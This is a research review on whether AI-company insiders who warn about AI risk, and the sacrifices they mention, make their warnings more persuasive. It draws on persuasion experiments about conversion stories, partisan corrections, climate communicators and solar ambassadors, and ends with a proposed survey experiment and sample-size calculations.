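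Attribution theory also suggests that leaving could weaken the message. A researcher who still works at an AI company has reasons to keep quiet, including a salary and a manager, so a public warning from them should be more surprising than one from someone who has left. By this reasoning, Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon and stayed at Anthropic, might have been more persuasive than Coxon, unless listeners thought he was advertising the power of Anthropic's models.

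Turning against a former side may not help if the claim is too extreme. Wood predicted that a speaker who takes an unexpected position would lose the advantage when that position is far from what listeners already believe. Listeners would not accept that the facts could plausibly have led the speaker to it, and would look for some other bias to explain it. A warning of human extinction could have this problem with people who find the idea absurd, while a claim that a company skipped a safety test probably would not.

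In a much-cited 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal argued for stronger courts, against his obvious interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, cites the experiment as evidence that people trust a speaker more when the speaker has nothing to gain. Wood lists it among about ten studies in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people. Other studies did not find the effect, perhaps because participants had no firm expectations for the speaker to contradict.

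The criminal had not changed sides, though. He still stood to gain from weak courts when he argued for strong ones. A former employee who has sold or given up all shares in a company no longer has a financial interest in its success, so criticising it does not go against that person's interest in the same way.

### An environmentalist who changed his mind

The British environmentalist Mark Lynas campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, then decided he had been wrong and explained why in a talk at the 2013 Oxford Farming Conference. In the spring of 2017, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed excerpts from the talk to 727 American adults (*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, 2019).

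A conversion story might persuade people for two reasons. Admitting a change of mind may make the speaker seem more trustworthy. In a 1973 experiment by Dutton, "maverick" speakers who had abandoned a career seemed more trustworthy, and changed more opinions, than speakers who gave their organisation's usual line. Levine and Valle found in 1975 that people thought better of a reformed alcoholic who spoke against drinking than of a lifelong teetotaller. The story may also make the arguments seem stronger, because the speaker has to explain what was wrong with the old view.

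Lyons and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three videos. Each opened with a title card naming two of Lynas's books about climate change. In the plain version, he said that GM crops need less insecticide, have brought farmers in developing countries billions of dollars, and were wanted enough by some farmers that they pirated them, and that genetic modification is safer and more precise than conventional methods. In a second version of about the same length, he first listed the opposite beliefs he used to hold and called them myths, then made the same four points. The longest version added why he changed his mind. He said he had realised that the anti-GM movement he helped lead was rejecting science, while his climate campaigning depended on it, so he read more of the research.

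| Video | Length | Viewers who thought Lynas had changed his mind | Credibility compared with the plain case (seven-point scale) | Argument strength compared with the plain case (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain case for GM crops | 1 min 30 s | 54% | – | – |
| Old and new views | 1 min 23 s | 92% | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.28 |
| Old and new views, with reasons for the change | 3 min 15 s | 91% | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.28 |

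Both conversion videos made the arguments seem stronger, by about d = 0.28. Neither significantly changed how credible Lynas seemed, although the margins of error include a gain of up to about d = 0.3 from the longest video. The videos also did not significantly change what people thought of his motives, such as whether he had gathered new information or whether others had manipulated him. The detailed account of his change of mind did not make the arguments seem any stronger than the short one did.

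Lyons and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much the message changed attitudes to GM crops through each of these ratings. The attitude scale combined questions about safety, eating GM crops, labelling and a ban, and had a standard deviation of 0.75. Attitudes were 0.53 points more favourable for each extra point of rated argument strength. Multiplying this by the message's 0.28-point effect on rated argument strength gives an effect on attitudes of about 0.15 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The effect through credibility was 0.01 points or less. The researchers concluded that conversion messages work through strong arguments and not through the speaker's credibility.

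As in Johanna's experiment, random assignment supports only part of this conclusion. The videos raised ratings of argument strength, but the link between those ratings and attitudes may partly reflect participants' existing views of GM crops. Participants also answered the attitude questions before they rated the arguments, so some may have chosen ratings to match the attitudes they had just expressed. The two measures also overlap, because one item on argument strength measured whether the argument had helped people feel confident about GM crops.

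Credibility could also have had an indirect effect, since people may find an argument stronger when they trust the speaker. The analysis treated credibility and argument strength as separate routes, so it would have counted any such effect under argument strength.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* says that people who saw a conversion video ended up with more favourable attitudes than people who saw the plain one, but Lyons and colleagues do not report a separate test of that difference. Adding up the routes in their analysis, including a small negative effect that neither credibility nor argument strength explains, gives a total effect of about 0.08 points (d ≈ 0.11) for the short conversion video and 0.13 points (d ≈ 0.17) for the long one. The main analysis included 597 people, or about 200 per video if the groups were equal, so each d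 has a margin of error of around 0.2. The conversion story may well have helped, but the randomized comparison alone doesn't establish that it changed attitudes.

The plain video was also hard to improve on, because more than half of the people who saw it thought Lynas had changed his mind, though it didn't say so. The title card may be partly responsible, since viewers might not expect an author of books on climate change to support GM crops. If so, all three groups heard a speaker whose position was unexpected, and the experiment tested only what telling the story adds. A video of an unknown agricultural scientist making the same four points would have better tested whether Lynas's background helped.

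The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of changing sides from the effect of answering objections. In the conversion videos, Lynas raised the usual criticisms of GM crops and rejected them. Earlier research cited by Lyons and colleagues found that messages of this kind are more persuasive than one-sided messages. A lifelong supporter of GM crops who raised and answered the same criticisms might have been just as persuasive.

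Lyons and colleagues suggest that surprise made people examine the arguments more carefully, which could make any change in attitude last longer, but they measured neither how carefully people thought nor how long the effect lasted. Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe evidence for the opposite effect. When a speaker takes an unexpected position, people who don't especially enjoy thinking hard assume it must be true and examine the arguments less. If surprise makes listeners less careful, a former employee could persuade them even with vague arguments, but if it makes them more careful, vague arguments would do a campaign more harm. Testing this would require strong and weak versions of the same case, and Lynas gave only one version.

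### Politicians who break with their party

Political scientists have run similar experiments with politicians who contradict their own party. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2017) studied a false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010, two months after Congress passed the law, 1,701 American adults took part. Some read nothing about the rumour, some read only the rumour, and others read the rumour with a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people. Two further groups read that correction plus a quotation from either the Republican senator John Isakson or the Democratic representative Earl Blumenauer.

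The table gives the share of people who rejected the rumour. "Attentive" respondents are the 55% who passed two checks that they were following instructions. The last two columns cover only those who also answered a second survey about a week later.

| What people read | Everyone | Attentive | Returning group, at first | Returning group, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
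| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus a Republican | 58% | 69% | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus a Democrat | 54% | 60% | 61% | 53% |

Across the whole sample, the Republican's correction worked almost no better than the non-partisan one. Among attentive people, it did nine points better than either alternative, but neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068 against the non-partisan correction and p = 0.147 against the Democrat's). A week later, it was still ahead of the others but had lost about ten points, and people who had read it rejected the rumour about as often as people who had read nothing.

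Among attentive people, 48% supported the law itself after reading the Republican's correction, compared with 37% after reading the Democrat's (p = 0.027). As the expected speaker, the Democrat may have reminded readers that the issue was partisan, as the warnings about ChatGPT's political bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. But with several versions and outcomes to compare, one difference of this size could be due to chance.

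Isakson's motives were also mixed. He was contradicting a rumour that helped his party, but he had helped to draft the part of the law that the rumour was about. A reader who knew this could see him as a brave dissenter, as a man defending his own work, or as someone who knew what the text said. People could see former AI employees in the same three ways, and the employees' inside knowledge may be more persuasive than their independence.

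Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, kept the text more constant. Their 1,338 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a Republican senator's claim that humans are not causing global warming. Some also read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans. All three cited the same findings from an international panel of climate scientists and the same quotation about deferring to experts. The Republican correction was the most likely to persuade people that scientists agree about climate change, and UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reported that this was true whatever the reader's politics.

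An earlier pilot study by Benegal and Scruggs makes the main result less certain. On a ten-point scale, the average belief that the climate is changing was 7.97 with no correction, 8.48 after a correction citing the scientific panel, and 8.36 after one from Republicans. Among Republicans, the average was higher after the Republican correction than after the scientific one (7.61 against 7.20), but only 64 and 46 of them read those versions, so the difference is well within the margin of error. The texts also differed in the pilot, so the main study is better evidence. But only about a fifth of the main sample were Republicans, and the researchers removed people who failed a question about the article, which can leave the groups less alike than random assignment made them.

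In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) suggest that Republicans who accept climate science are persuasive because they are rare and may suffer politically for it. AI insiders could become less rare with each resignation, making it less surprising that someone who worked at an AI company is worried. But a growing number of worried insiders might also be persuasive as a sign that they agree.

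*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) later tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. Adding a scientific consensus and an endorsement from the reader's own party did not reduce false beliefs more than a standard correction did. An endorsement from the opposing party made the correction less credible and may have strengthened the false belief. The standard correction is hard to improve on because it already contains the facts, which is also why Berinsky's non-partisan correction did nearly as well as the Republican's. An unexpected speaker seems to add little to a message that already includes good evidence.

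### From a change of mind to a change of job

Unlike Lynas, a researcher who leaves an AI company may not have changed their opinion. Some people join these companies because they are worried about AI and hope to make it safer. If one of them resigns and warns the public, a sceptical listener may ask why somebody so worried helped to build the technology. Lynas could answer a question like that by saying he had been wrong. A researcher who was worried from the start would instead have to explain what changed at the company. That explanation could be persuasive for other reasons, but Lyons and colleagues did not test it.

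Another difference is that Lynas moved from alarm to reassurance, and towards the view of most scientists, whereas a former AI employee usually goes from building a product to warning about it. Lyons and colleagues caution that a shift from support to opposition might work differently. Only about 8% of their participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and only 19% thought it was a very important issue, so people who have followed the news about AI may be harder to persuade.

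It is also unclear which side an AI insider has turned against. A tobacco scientist who said in the 1990s that cigarettes were addictive contradicted the industry's public position. But Musk, Altman and Amodei have all said that AI could be catastrophic, so a former employee who says the same is partly repeating what the employer has said. The warning is unexpected only when the former employee accuses the company of something its leaders deny, such as carelessness with a particular model.

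Public reactions to famous whistleblowers from other industries combine the effect of the speaker with the effect of the evidence. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021, both revealed things that outsiders did not know, and Haugen brought thousands of internal documents. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which some people learned the facts from the whistleblower and others learned the same facts from a journalist or a regulator. Dutton's maverick study and the study of the lawyer with an industrial past come closer to this, but both are about 50 years old.

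The Lynas experiment suggests a way to write the script. A former employee who once believed the company's assurances could repeat them fairly, say why they had seemed convincing, and then describe what showed them to be wrong. This need not take long, since the short conversion video ran less than a minute and a half. A former employee who never believed the assurances can't truthfully tell a conversion story but, like a scientist or an activist, can still state the company's best argument and answer it.

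## Does a stated personal sacrifice add persuasive force?

A former employee's script can also say what the speaker gave up by leaving. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this makes a warning about AI more persuasive. The closest evidence concerns climate researchers, people who promote solar panels, and whistleblowers. It suggests that audiences care whether speakers act as though they believe their own advice, but gives little sign that a large sacrifice persuades more than a small one.

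### What a sacrifice tells the listener

A costly signal is informative because some people find it harder to send than others. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. A researcher who only wanted attention could have waited for the shares to vest and resigned just as publicly, while one who thought the company was endangering everybody might not have wanted to wait. His early departure should therefore make listeners more confident that he is sincere.

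Suppose that 20% of sincere critics would give up their shares, but only 5% of insincere ones would. The sacrifice is then four times as likely from a sincere critic as from an insincere one. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere by this likelihood ratio of 4. A listener who starts at 50% (odds of 1:1) moves to 80% (4:1), a gain of 30 percentage points. A listener who starts at 90% (9:1) moves to about 97% (36:1), a gain of about 7 points.

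If most people already believe a former insider is sincere because of the resignation and public accusations against the employer, mentioning the lost shares can't add much. It should matter more to listeners who suspect a publicity stunt.

In this example, 80% of sincere critics and 95% of insincere ones would keep their shares, so learning that a critic kept them only slightly lowers a listener's confidence that the critic is sincere, from 50% to about 46%.

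Sincere people can be wrong, and many have given up savings and careers for prophecies that failed. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger is serious. A warning from a speaker they knew to be sincere would raise that to 60%, and one from a speaker they knew to be insincere would leave it at 30%. If the listener is 50% confident that the speaker is sincere, the warning raises their estimate to 45%, and learning of the speaker's sacrifice adds another 9 points. If they are already 90% confident, the warning raises it to 57%, and the sacrifice adds only about 2 points.

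This calculation treats sincerity as all or nothing. A mildly worried researcher would probably wait two months for the shares, so leaving early may also show how worried the speaker is. That could persuade someone who never doubted the speaker's honesty, if they think the speaker is in a position to know.

The calculation also assumes that the listener believes the sacrifice happened. A resignation is easy to confirm, but few people can check the terms of a share agreement. If another 5% of insincere critics would invent a loss, 10% of them would claim one, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2. The listener who started at 50% would then reach only 67%. A news outlet that confirms the loss can reverse some of this drop, but it can't easily establish how much the loss hurt. Coxon, for instance, still had OpenAI equity, which made his sacrifice easier to afford.

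### Climate researchers and their own energy use

A climate researcher who tells people to save energy while living in a large, inefficient house gives them a reason to doubt the advice. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) tested how much this matters. In May 2017, 3,646 Americans recruited through an online marketplace read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax.

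An audience member then asked how much energy he used at home. In one version he had a modest house, a low bill and efficient appliances. In the other he had a large house and a high bill, and had not bought efficient appliances or switched to green electricity. The experimenters assigned both the policy and the answer at random.

Participants rated the researcher's credibility by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements, which together gave a score from −1 to +1. The frugal researcher averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. The team's first experiment, in 2016, found a similar gap (+0.55 and 0.00). Judging by the published regression, the 2017 gap was about one standard deviation, which is very large for a difference between messengers. But one of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, so some of the gap was almost guaranteed. If every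 participant had agreed with that statement about the frugal researcher and disagreed with it about the wasteful one, it would have added only 0.33 to the gap, so other ratings must have differed too.

Support for the policies changed much less. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when the researcher was frugal (roughly d = 0.23). For renewable energy, which nearly everyone already supported, the difference was 0.07 points and not statistically significant.

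Attari and colleagues also report that the share of people intending to save energy at home rose from 32% at the lowest credibility score to 92% at the highest. As in Johanna's experiment, participants' existing views may explain part of that link. The randomized part of the study moved average credibility by only 0.44 points. If the whole link between credibility and intention is causal, that change would raise the share intending to save energy from about 72% to 84%, based on a logistic curve through the two published percentages.

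Both versions mentioned the researcher's energy use, so the gap may come mostly from people penalizing waste rather than rewarding frugality. A campaign deciding whether to mention a speaker's lost shares faces a different choice, because few listeners will assume the speaker is a hypocrite if it says nothing.

A second experiment comes closer to varying the size of a sacrifice. In March 2016, 1,772 people read about a researcher who had been wasteful, either at home or by flying all over the world to give talks. In the home versions, he changed nothing, replaced his light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat, or moved to a smaller house with better insulation and solar panels. Attari and colleagues found that both the small and the large reform made him about as credible as the low-footprint researchers in the team's first experiment. That comparison is between separate samples, but the experimenters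 randomized the degree of reform.

Moving house costs much more than buying light bulbs, so if participants had treated the reform as a costly signal, moving should have earned the researcher noticeably more credibility. They seem to have cared mainly that he had started following his own advice.

Other results from the first experiment are also better explained by consistency than by sacrifice. Buying carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, improved people's impression of researchers but did not fully repair the damage, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that people reacted more strongly to home energy use than to flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that people excuse flights as part of the job.

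A former AI employee would act consistently with the warning by no longer building the technology, whether or not they lost money by leaving. The results on reform are encouraging for them, because participants judged the researcher by his current behavior and largely forgave his past. It is harder for an executive to persuade people of the risk of extinction while building more powerful models, and it might also be harder for a former employee who keeps a large shareholding.

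### Promoters who bought solar panels

*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018) measured what people did as well as what they said. It covered a solar campaign in 58 Connecticut towns with a combined 1.4 million residents. A volunteer "ambassador" in each town encouraged neighbours to buy panels at a group discount. Ambassadors who installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not.

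Ambassadors weren't randomly assigned to install panels, so the keenest may have been more likely both to buy them and to knock on doors. In a near-final draft of the same paper, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues try to rule this out by using the suitability of the ambassador's roof as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether the ambassador installs panels but should not otherwise affect recruitment. Shade and roof shape have little to do with enthusiasm, so if towns where the ambassador had a suitable roof also recruited more residents, the ambassador's own panels are a more likely explanation than enthusiasm. They estimate that the ambassador's panels led to 27 more installations per town, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 45.

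The method would mislead if ambassadors with sunny roofs tended to live in towns where everybody had sunny roofs. At least the researchers' simpler regression gave a similar answer when they controlled for the number of suitable homes in each town.

Researchers call the ambassador's panels a credibility-enhancing display, an action that benefits people who hold a belief but would be a bad choice for people who don't, such as eating a mushroom after telling others it is safe. Giving up shares partly fits, because someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years has less use for an investment that pays off later.

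Three survey experiments then randomized the ambassador's behaviour. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador who had either installed panels or chosen not to. They rated their own likelihood of installing panels on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if not (d = 0.75).

The second experiment, with 399 people, tested what happens when the audience already knows what the speaker believes. Participants read that they had overheard the ambassador praise or dismiss solar panels in confidence. The experimenters separately varied whether the ambassador had installed any. The overheard opinion had a much larger effect (5.20 after praise, 2.40 after dismissal) than installing panels, which added only 0.40 points on average (d = 0.25). An ambassador who believed in solar but had no panels scored 4.89, compared with 2.46 for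 one who had panels but privately thought them useless.

This is roughly what the Bayes example predicts, because an act that reveals beliefs is less useful once people know the beliefs. But the average of 0.40 includes ambassadors whom participants had heard dismissing the product, and hardly anything could have made their appeal persuasive. For ambassadors who sincerely believed in solar, the published averages imply that installing panels raised interest from about 4.9 to 5.5. That 0.6-point gain has a margin of error of around 0.4, but it is more than half the gain in the first experiment.

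So an action may add persuasive force even when sincerity is not in doubt. With solar panels, the ambassador's purchase shows that following the advice is practical, and people would wonder about drawbacks if an ambassador who believed in panels had not bought any. Neither reason applies well to AI, because the public has no AI shares to give up and would not find it strange that a scientist has none.

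In the third experiment, 1,206 people read about campaigns for less common behaviours, such as replacing lawns or buying only second-hand goods. Ambassadors who followed their own advice had an advantage of d = 0.33.

Solar panels aren't much of a financial sacrifice, since most buyers start saving money within a few years. The ambassadors' neighbours could see the panels or ask about them, and survey participants, who only read that the ambassador had installed them, had no reason to suspect a lie. Both the climate and the solar studies show that acting on one's own advice helps persuade an audience that believes the action took place, but they don't show what happens when a speaker claims to have lost money.

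### Whistleblowers' punishments and motives

Whistleblowers often lose something, and *National Security Whistleblowing* (Joseph, 2018) describes a planned experiment on whether people believe them more as a result. Joseph planned to assign 300 Americans to read one of three texts about people who leak government secrets. One described severe punishments and gave two examples of leakers who were sentenced to prison. Another said that leakers are very hard to prosecute and gave two examples of leakers who escaped punishment. The control text gave examples without saying what happened to the leakers. Participants would then estimate what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth.

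Joseph predicted that people would trust whistleblowers more if they thought the punishments for whistleblowing were harsh, because liars would have less reason to come forward. No results appear to be public. With about 100 people per text, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.4 or more. The examples also differed in ways unrelated to punishment. One of the men sent to prison had passed information to a lobbying group. Readers might well trust him less than Daniel Ellsberg, who avoided prison and had exposed a president's secret motives for continuing the Vietnam War.

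Joseph also predicted that harsh punishments would make people more likely to think that abuses go unreported. If AI researchers stand to lose a fortune by speaking out, their silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Mentioning lost equity could therefore change how listeners interpret the silence of the speaker's colleagues, even if it didn't make the speaker more credible. This would work best if the speaker explained that the same rules apply to everyone at the company.

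Other experiments vary the whistleblower's motives. In *Public Perceptions of Whistleblowing* (2016), Heumann, Friedes and colleagues combined a statewide poll with a laboratory experiment about an employee's protest, and found that self-interest made the employee's motives seem less pure. In *Stakeholders’ Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022), Richardson and Garner gave university alumni and members of fraternities and sororities descriptions of whistleblowers who were either altruistic or selfish, and either innocent or complicit in the wrongdoing. They measured how likeable, legitimate and credible the whistleblowers seemed, and whether participants intended to ostracize them.

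These outcomes measure what people think of the whistleblower, not whether they believe the allegation. Someone can admire an employee's motives and still think the allegation is mistaken, or dislike the employee and still believe it. An unselfish motive is also different from a personal loss, so Heumann and colleagues' result is a reason for former employees to deny a profit motive, as Coxon did, but not to stress their sacrifice.

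### When a sacrifice puts people off

A speaker who describes a great sacrifice may seem extreme or self-righteous. Psychologists call it "do-gooder derogation" when people dislike someone whose good behaviour makes their own look worse. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, looked for this effect in an experiment with 2,204 American adults.

Participants read about Katherine Branner, who mentioned her own habits and recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more than the standard one. The experimenters randomized her habits and whether she was a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. The highly sustainable Branner had a home among the most efficient 1%, ate no meat or cheese and never flew. The somewhat sustainable one had a home in the more efficient half and had cut back on meat and flights. The unsustainable one had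 thought about changing but had done very little.

| Branner's habits | Credibility as a scientist (−1 to +1) | Credibility as a neighbour (−1 to +1) | Interest in the plan, scientist (1 to 5) | Interest in the plan, neighbour (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

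Moderate effort was clearly better than almost none, especially for the scientist, but going further brought no benefit. With both roles combined, interest in the plan was 0.10 points lower for the highly sustainable Branner than for the somewhat sustainable one (p = 0.09), and her credibility was the same. This is weak evidence that extreme effort backfires but better evidence that it doesn't help, since the 95% interval for interest runs from 0.23 points lower to only 0.02 points higher.

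People may be less defensive about a former AI employee, because the employee isn't asking them to live the same way. Few members of the public will feel judged when an employee gives up shares, although researchers who stayed at the company might.

A messenger who takes a personal risk can still divide an audience along political lines. Atkinson, Wesselmann and Lannin describe the reaction to Alexander Vindman, an American army officer who reported concerns about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Some people saw him as a hero because of the risks he took, while others saw him as selfish or as a villain.

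Branner described her own good habits, and Sparkman and Attari caution that people might react differently if they learned about those habits from somebody else. A former employee worried about sounding self-righteous could let a journalist report the lost shares, which would also give the journalist a chance to check the claim.

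## What experiment would separate insider status from sacrifice?

Researchers could show everyone the same warning and change only the description of the person giving it. With seven groups of readers, they could separate the effect of having worked at an AI company from the effect of having sacrificed something. The differences between groups are likely to be small, so the experiment would probably need at least 7,000 people.

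### One warning and seven groups

The warning has to be one that every speaker could plausibly give, so it can't include inside knowledge. It might read:

> AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than people. The race gives them reasons to skimp on safety, and nobody knows how to reliably control such systems. Losing control of them could lead to human extinction. The law should require independent safety tests before any company builds a more powerful system.

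Real insiders' warnings can be this general. Coxon told Axios that he was worried about the future but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A former employee with a specific failure to report might be much more persuasive than this experiment would suggest.

A computer randomly assigns each participant to a group. The control group reads a text of the same length about something else, and the other groups read a description of an invented speaker followed by the warning. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 10. The averages in this table are also invented.

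| Group | Description of the speaker | Average concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | None | 5.5 |
| Activist | David Marsh, 41, is a full-time activist with an American campaign group. He gave an interview in March this year to speak out publicly. | 5.8 |
| Scientist | David Marsh, 41, is a computer scientist at an American research university. He gave an interview in March this year to speak out publicly. | 6.0 |
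| Executive | David Marsh, 41, is a senior executive at an American AI company. He gave an interview in March this year to speak out publicly. | 5.7 |
| Former employee | David Marsh, 41, is a former researcher at an American AI company. He gave an interview in March this year to speak out publicly. | 6.2 |
| Former employee who gave up equity | David Marsh, 41, is a former researcher at an American AI company. He gave up $2 million in company shares to speak out publicly. | 6.5 |
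| Scientist who gave up funding | David Marsh, 41, is a computer scientist at an American research university. He gave up $2 million in research funding to speak out publicly. | 6.1 |

Each description has 24 words. The former employee is called a "researcher" so that readers credit him with roughly the same technical skill as the scientist. The interview is included because readers would otherwise learn about a public act, as well as a financial loss, from the sacrifice sentence.

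Three subtractions answer the main questions:

- The insider effect is the former employee's average minus the scientist's, with no sacrifice in either description: 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2.
- The added effect of sacrifice is the former employee's average with the lost shares minus his average without them: 6.5 − 6.2 = 0.3.
- The extra effect of sacrifice for insiders is the former employee's gain from it minus the scientist's gain: (6.5 − 6.2) − (6.1 − 6.0) = 0.2.

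A campaign that tested only the former employee who gave up shares against the ordinary scientist would find a gap of 0.5. It might conclude that insiders are much more persuasive, although 0.3 of the gap came from the sentence about shares.

Comparing the former employee with a scientist who gave up funding tests whether the sentence about sacrifice would help any speaker. If both speakers gained 0.3 from it, a sacrifice would be useful to any messenger who could truthfully claim one. A larger gain for the former employee would suggest that the sacrifice reduces a suspicion people have mainly about insiders, such as that they are promoting their own shares.

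A comparable loss for the scientist is hard to find. Research funding pays for a laboratory, so readers may not see losing it as a personal sacrifice. Consulting fees are personal income, but they would suggest that the scientist had worked for AI companies and was partly an insider. A pilot study could show a few hundred people several possible losses and ask how much each would hurt the speaker and how well he seems to know the industry. The researchers could then choose the loss rated closest to the shares that doesn't make the scientist seem like an insider.

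The three subtractions don't use the activist or the executive, but campaigners need both to compare all four messengers. Including the executive would also test whether people's distrust of AI companies extends to warnings from their executives. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much".

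### What readers assume about the speaker

When an experiment changes the speaker from "scientist" to "former researcher at an American AI company", readers may also picture someone richer, angrier, less left-wing and better informed about unreleased systems. Random assignment makes the groups of readers similar, but each group may still imagine a speaker who differs in these other ways.

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain that the researcher has to assume two versions of a text are information equivalent, meaning that they differ in what readers believe about the feature under study and in nothing else that could affect the answers. If that assumption is false, the difference between the groups is still a real effect of the words, but the feature may not have caused it.

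To see how often readers fill in such details, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the simplest version, people who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. The two groups' answers differed on all ten background questions. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did not help.

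These assumptions may not matter to a campaign choosing a spokesperson, because real audiences will make them too and the campaign can use the description that works best. They matter to a researcher who wants to know why that description works, or whether the result would hold for a former employee who is poor or conservative.

Some of what participants assume about an insider is part of being one. People learn about an AI company by working there, so an experiment that made the scientist equally knowledgeable about the company would remove much of the insider effect. The speaker's politics are not part of being an insider in this way, because taking the job probably didn't determine them.

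| Assumption | How the description may change it | Detail to give about every speaker | Question to ask afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | A former employee has seen unreleased systems | "He has studied AI for 15 years." | How much does he know about what happens inside AI companies? |
| Wealth | Someone who can give up $2 million must have plenty left | None that suits all the speakers | How well off was he ten years ago? |
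| Politics | Activists and university scientists are left-wing | "He has voted for both parties." | Which party did he prefer ten years ago? |
| Grievance | A former employee fell out with his managers | "He is on good terms with people at AI companies." | How angry is he with AI companies? |

The questions ask about the speaker's life ten years ago, a technique that Dafoe and colleagues used. A speaker's job could have affected his wealth today, but not his wealth before he took the job. If readers of the two descriptions give different answers about the past, the descriptions have changed a belief they were not meant to change. These questions should come after the ones about AI, so they don't prompt readers to think about the speaker's money or politics first.

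Readers' assumptions about the speaker's wealth are the hardest to control. Saying that he owns no shares in any AI company would make readers of the plain former-employee description wonder what happened to his shares. Some would guess that he gave them up, which that description is meant to leave out. Readers would also find it hard to believe that an executive owns no shares.

Even plausible extra details have limits. In the nuclear experiment, information about trade and alliances brought the two groups' beliefs about those subjects closer together, but left large differences in their beliefs about religion and race. Adding relevant context to a scenario can also weaken the effect under study, as Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) found in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, apparently because people were worse at remembering the part that varied. The best compromise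 is probably to tell readers about the speaker's politics and his good relations with the industry, and to use follow-up questions for the rest.

*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving a detail to some participants and withholding it from others. If the former employee led the scientist by 0.2 points when readers were told nothing about the speaker's politics, and by 0.1 when they were told he had voted for both parties, assumptions about politics would probably account for about half of the lead. But detecting a difference that small would take many more participants.

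Dafoe and colleagues had the most success when they made the feature look like an accident. In one version of their scenario, an officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either died, and the army took power, or survived, and the country stayed democratic. Because luck decided the outcome, readers had much less reason to think the two countries had differed beforehand.

If a company cancelled a former employee's shares by mistake, his loss would not be evidence of his sincerity, because he hadn't chosen it. Testing only an accidental loss would therefore defeat the purpose of testing a sacrifice, but an eighth group could read about one for comparison. If the accidental loss raised concern about AI as much as the voluntary one, the effect would probably come from sympathy rather than from costly signaling.

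### How many people the experiment needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. When two groups have n people each, the standard error of the gap between their averages is √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

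n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.68 / d².

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many people. This formula applies to both the insider effect and the added effect of sacrifice, since each is a difference between two groups.

The extra effect of sacrifice for insiders is an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. It is calculated from four group averages, each with its own random error, so its standard error is √(4/n) and the formula becomes n = 31.36 / d². Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many people per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups, and four times as many in total because there are four groups instead of two.

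| Size of the effect (d) | People per group, two groups | Total for two groups | People per group, interaction | Total for the interaction's four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 392 | 784 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | 3,136 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 12,544 | 12,544 | 50,176 |

An effect of 0.10 is a reasonable target, since even trusted and distrusted sources usually differ by only 0.24 to 0.33 among people who already have an opinion. Seven groups of 1,568 would require 10,976 people, and the smallest interaction the experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.14.

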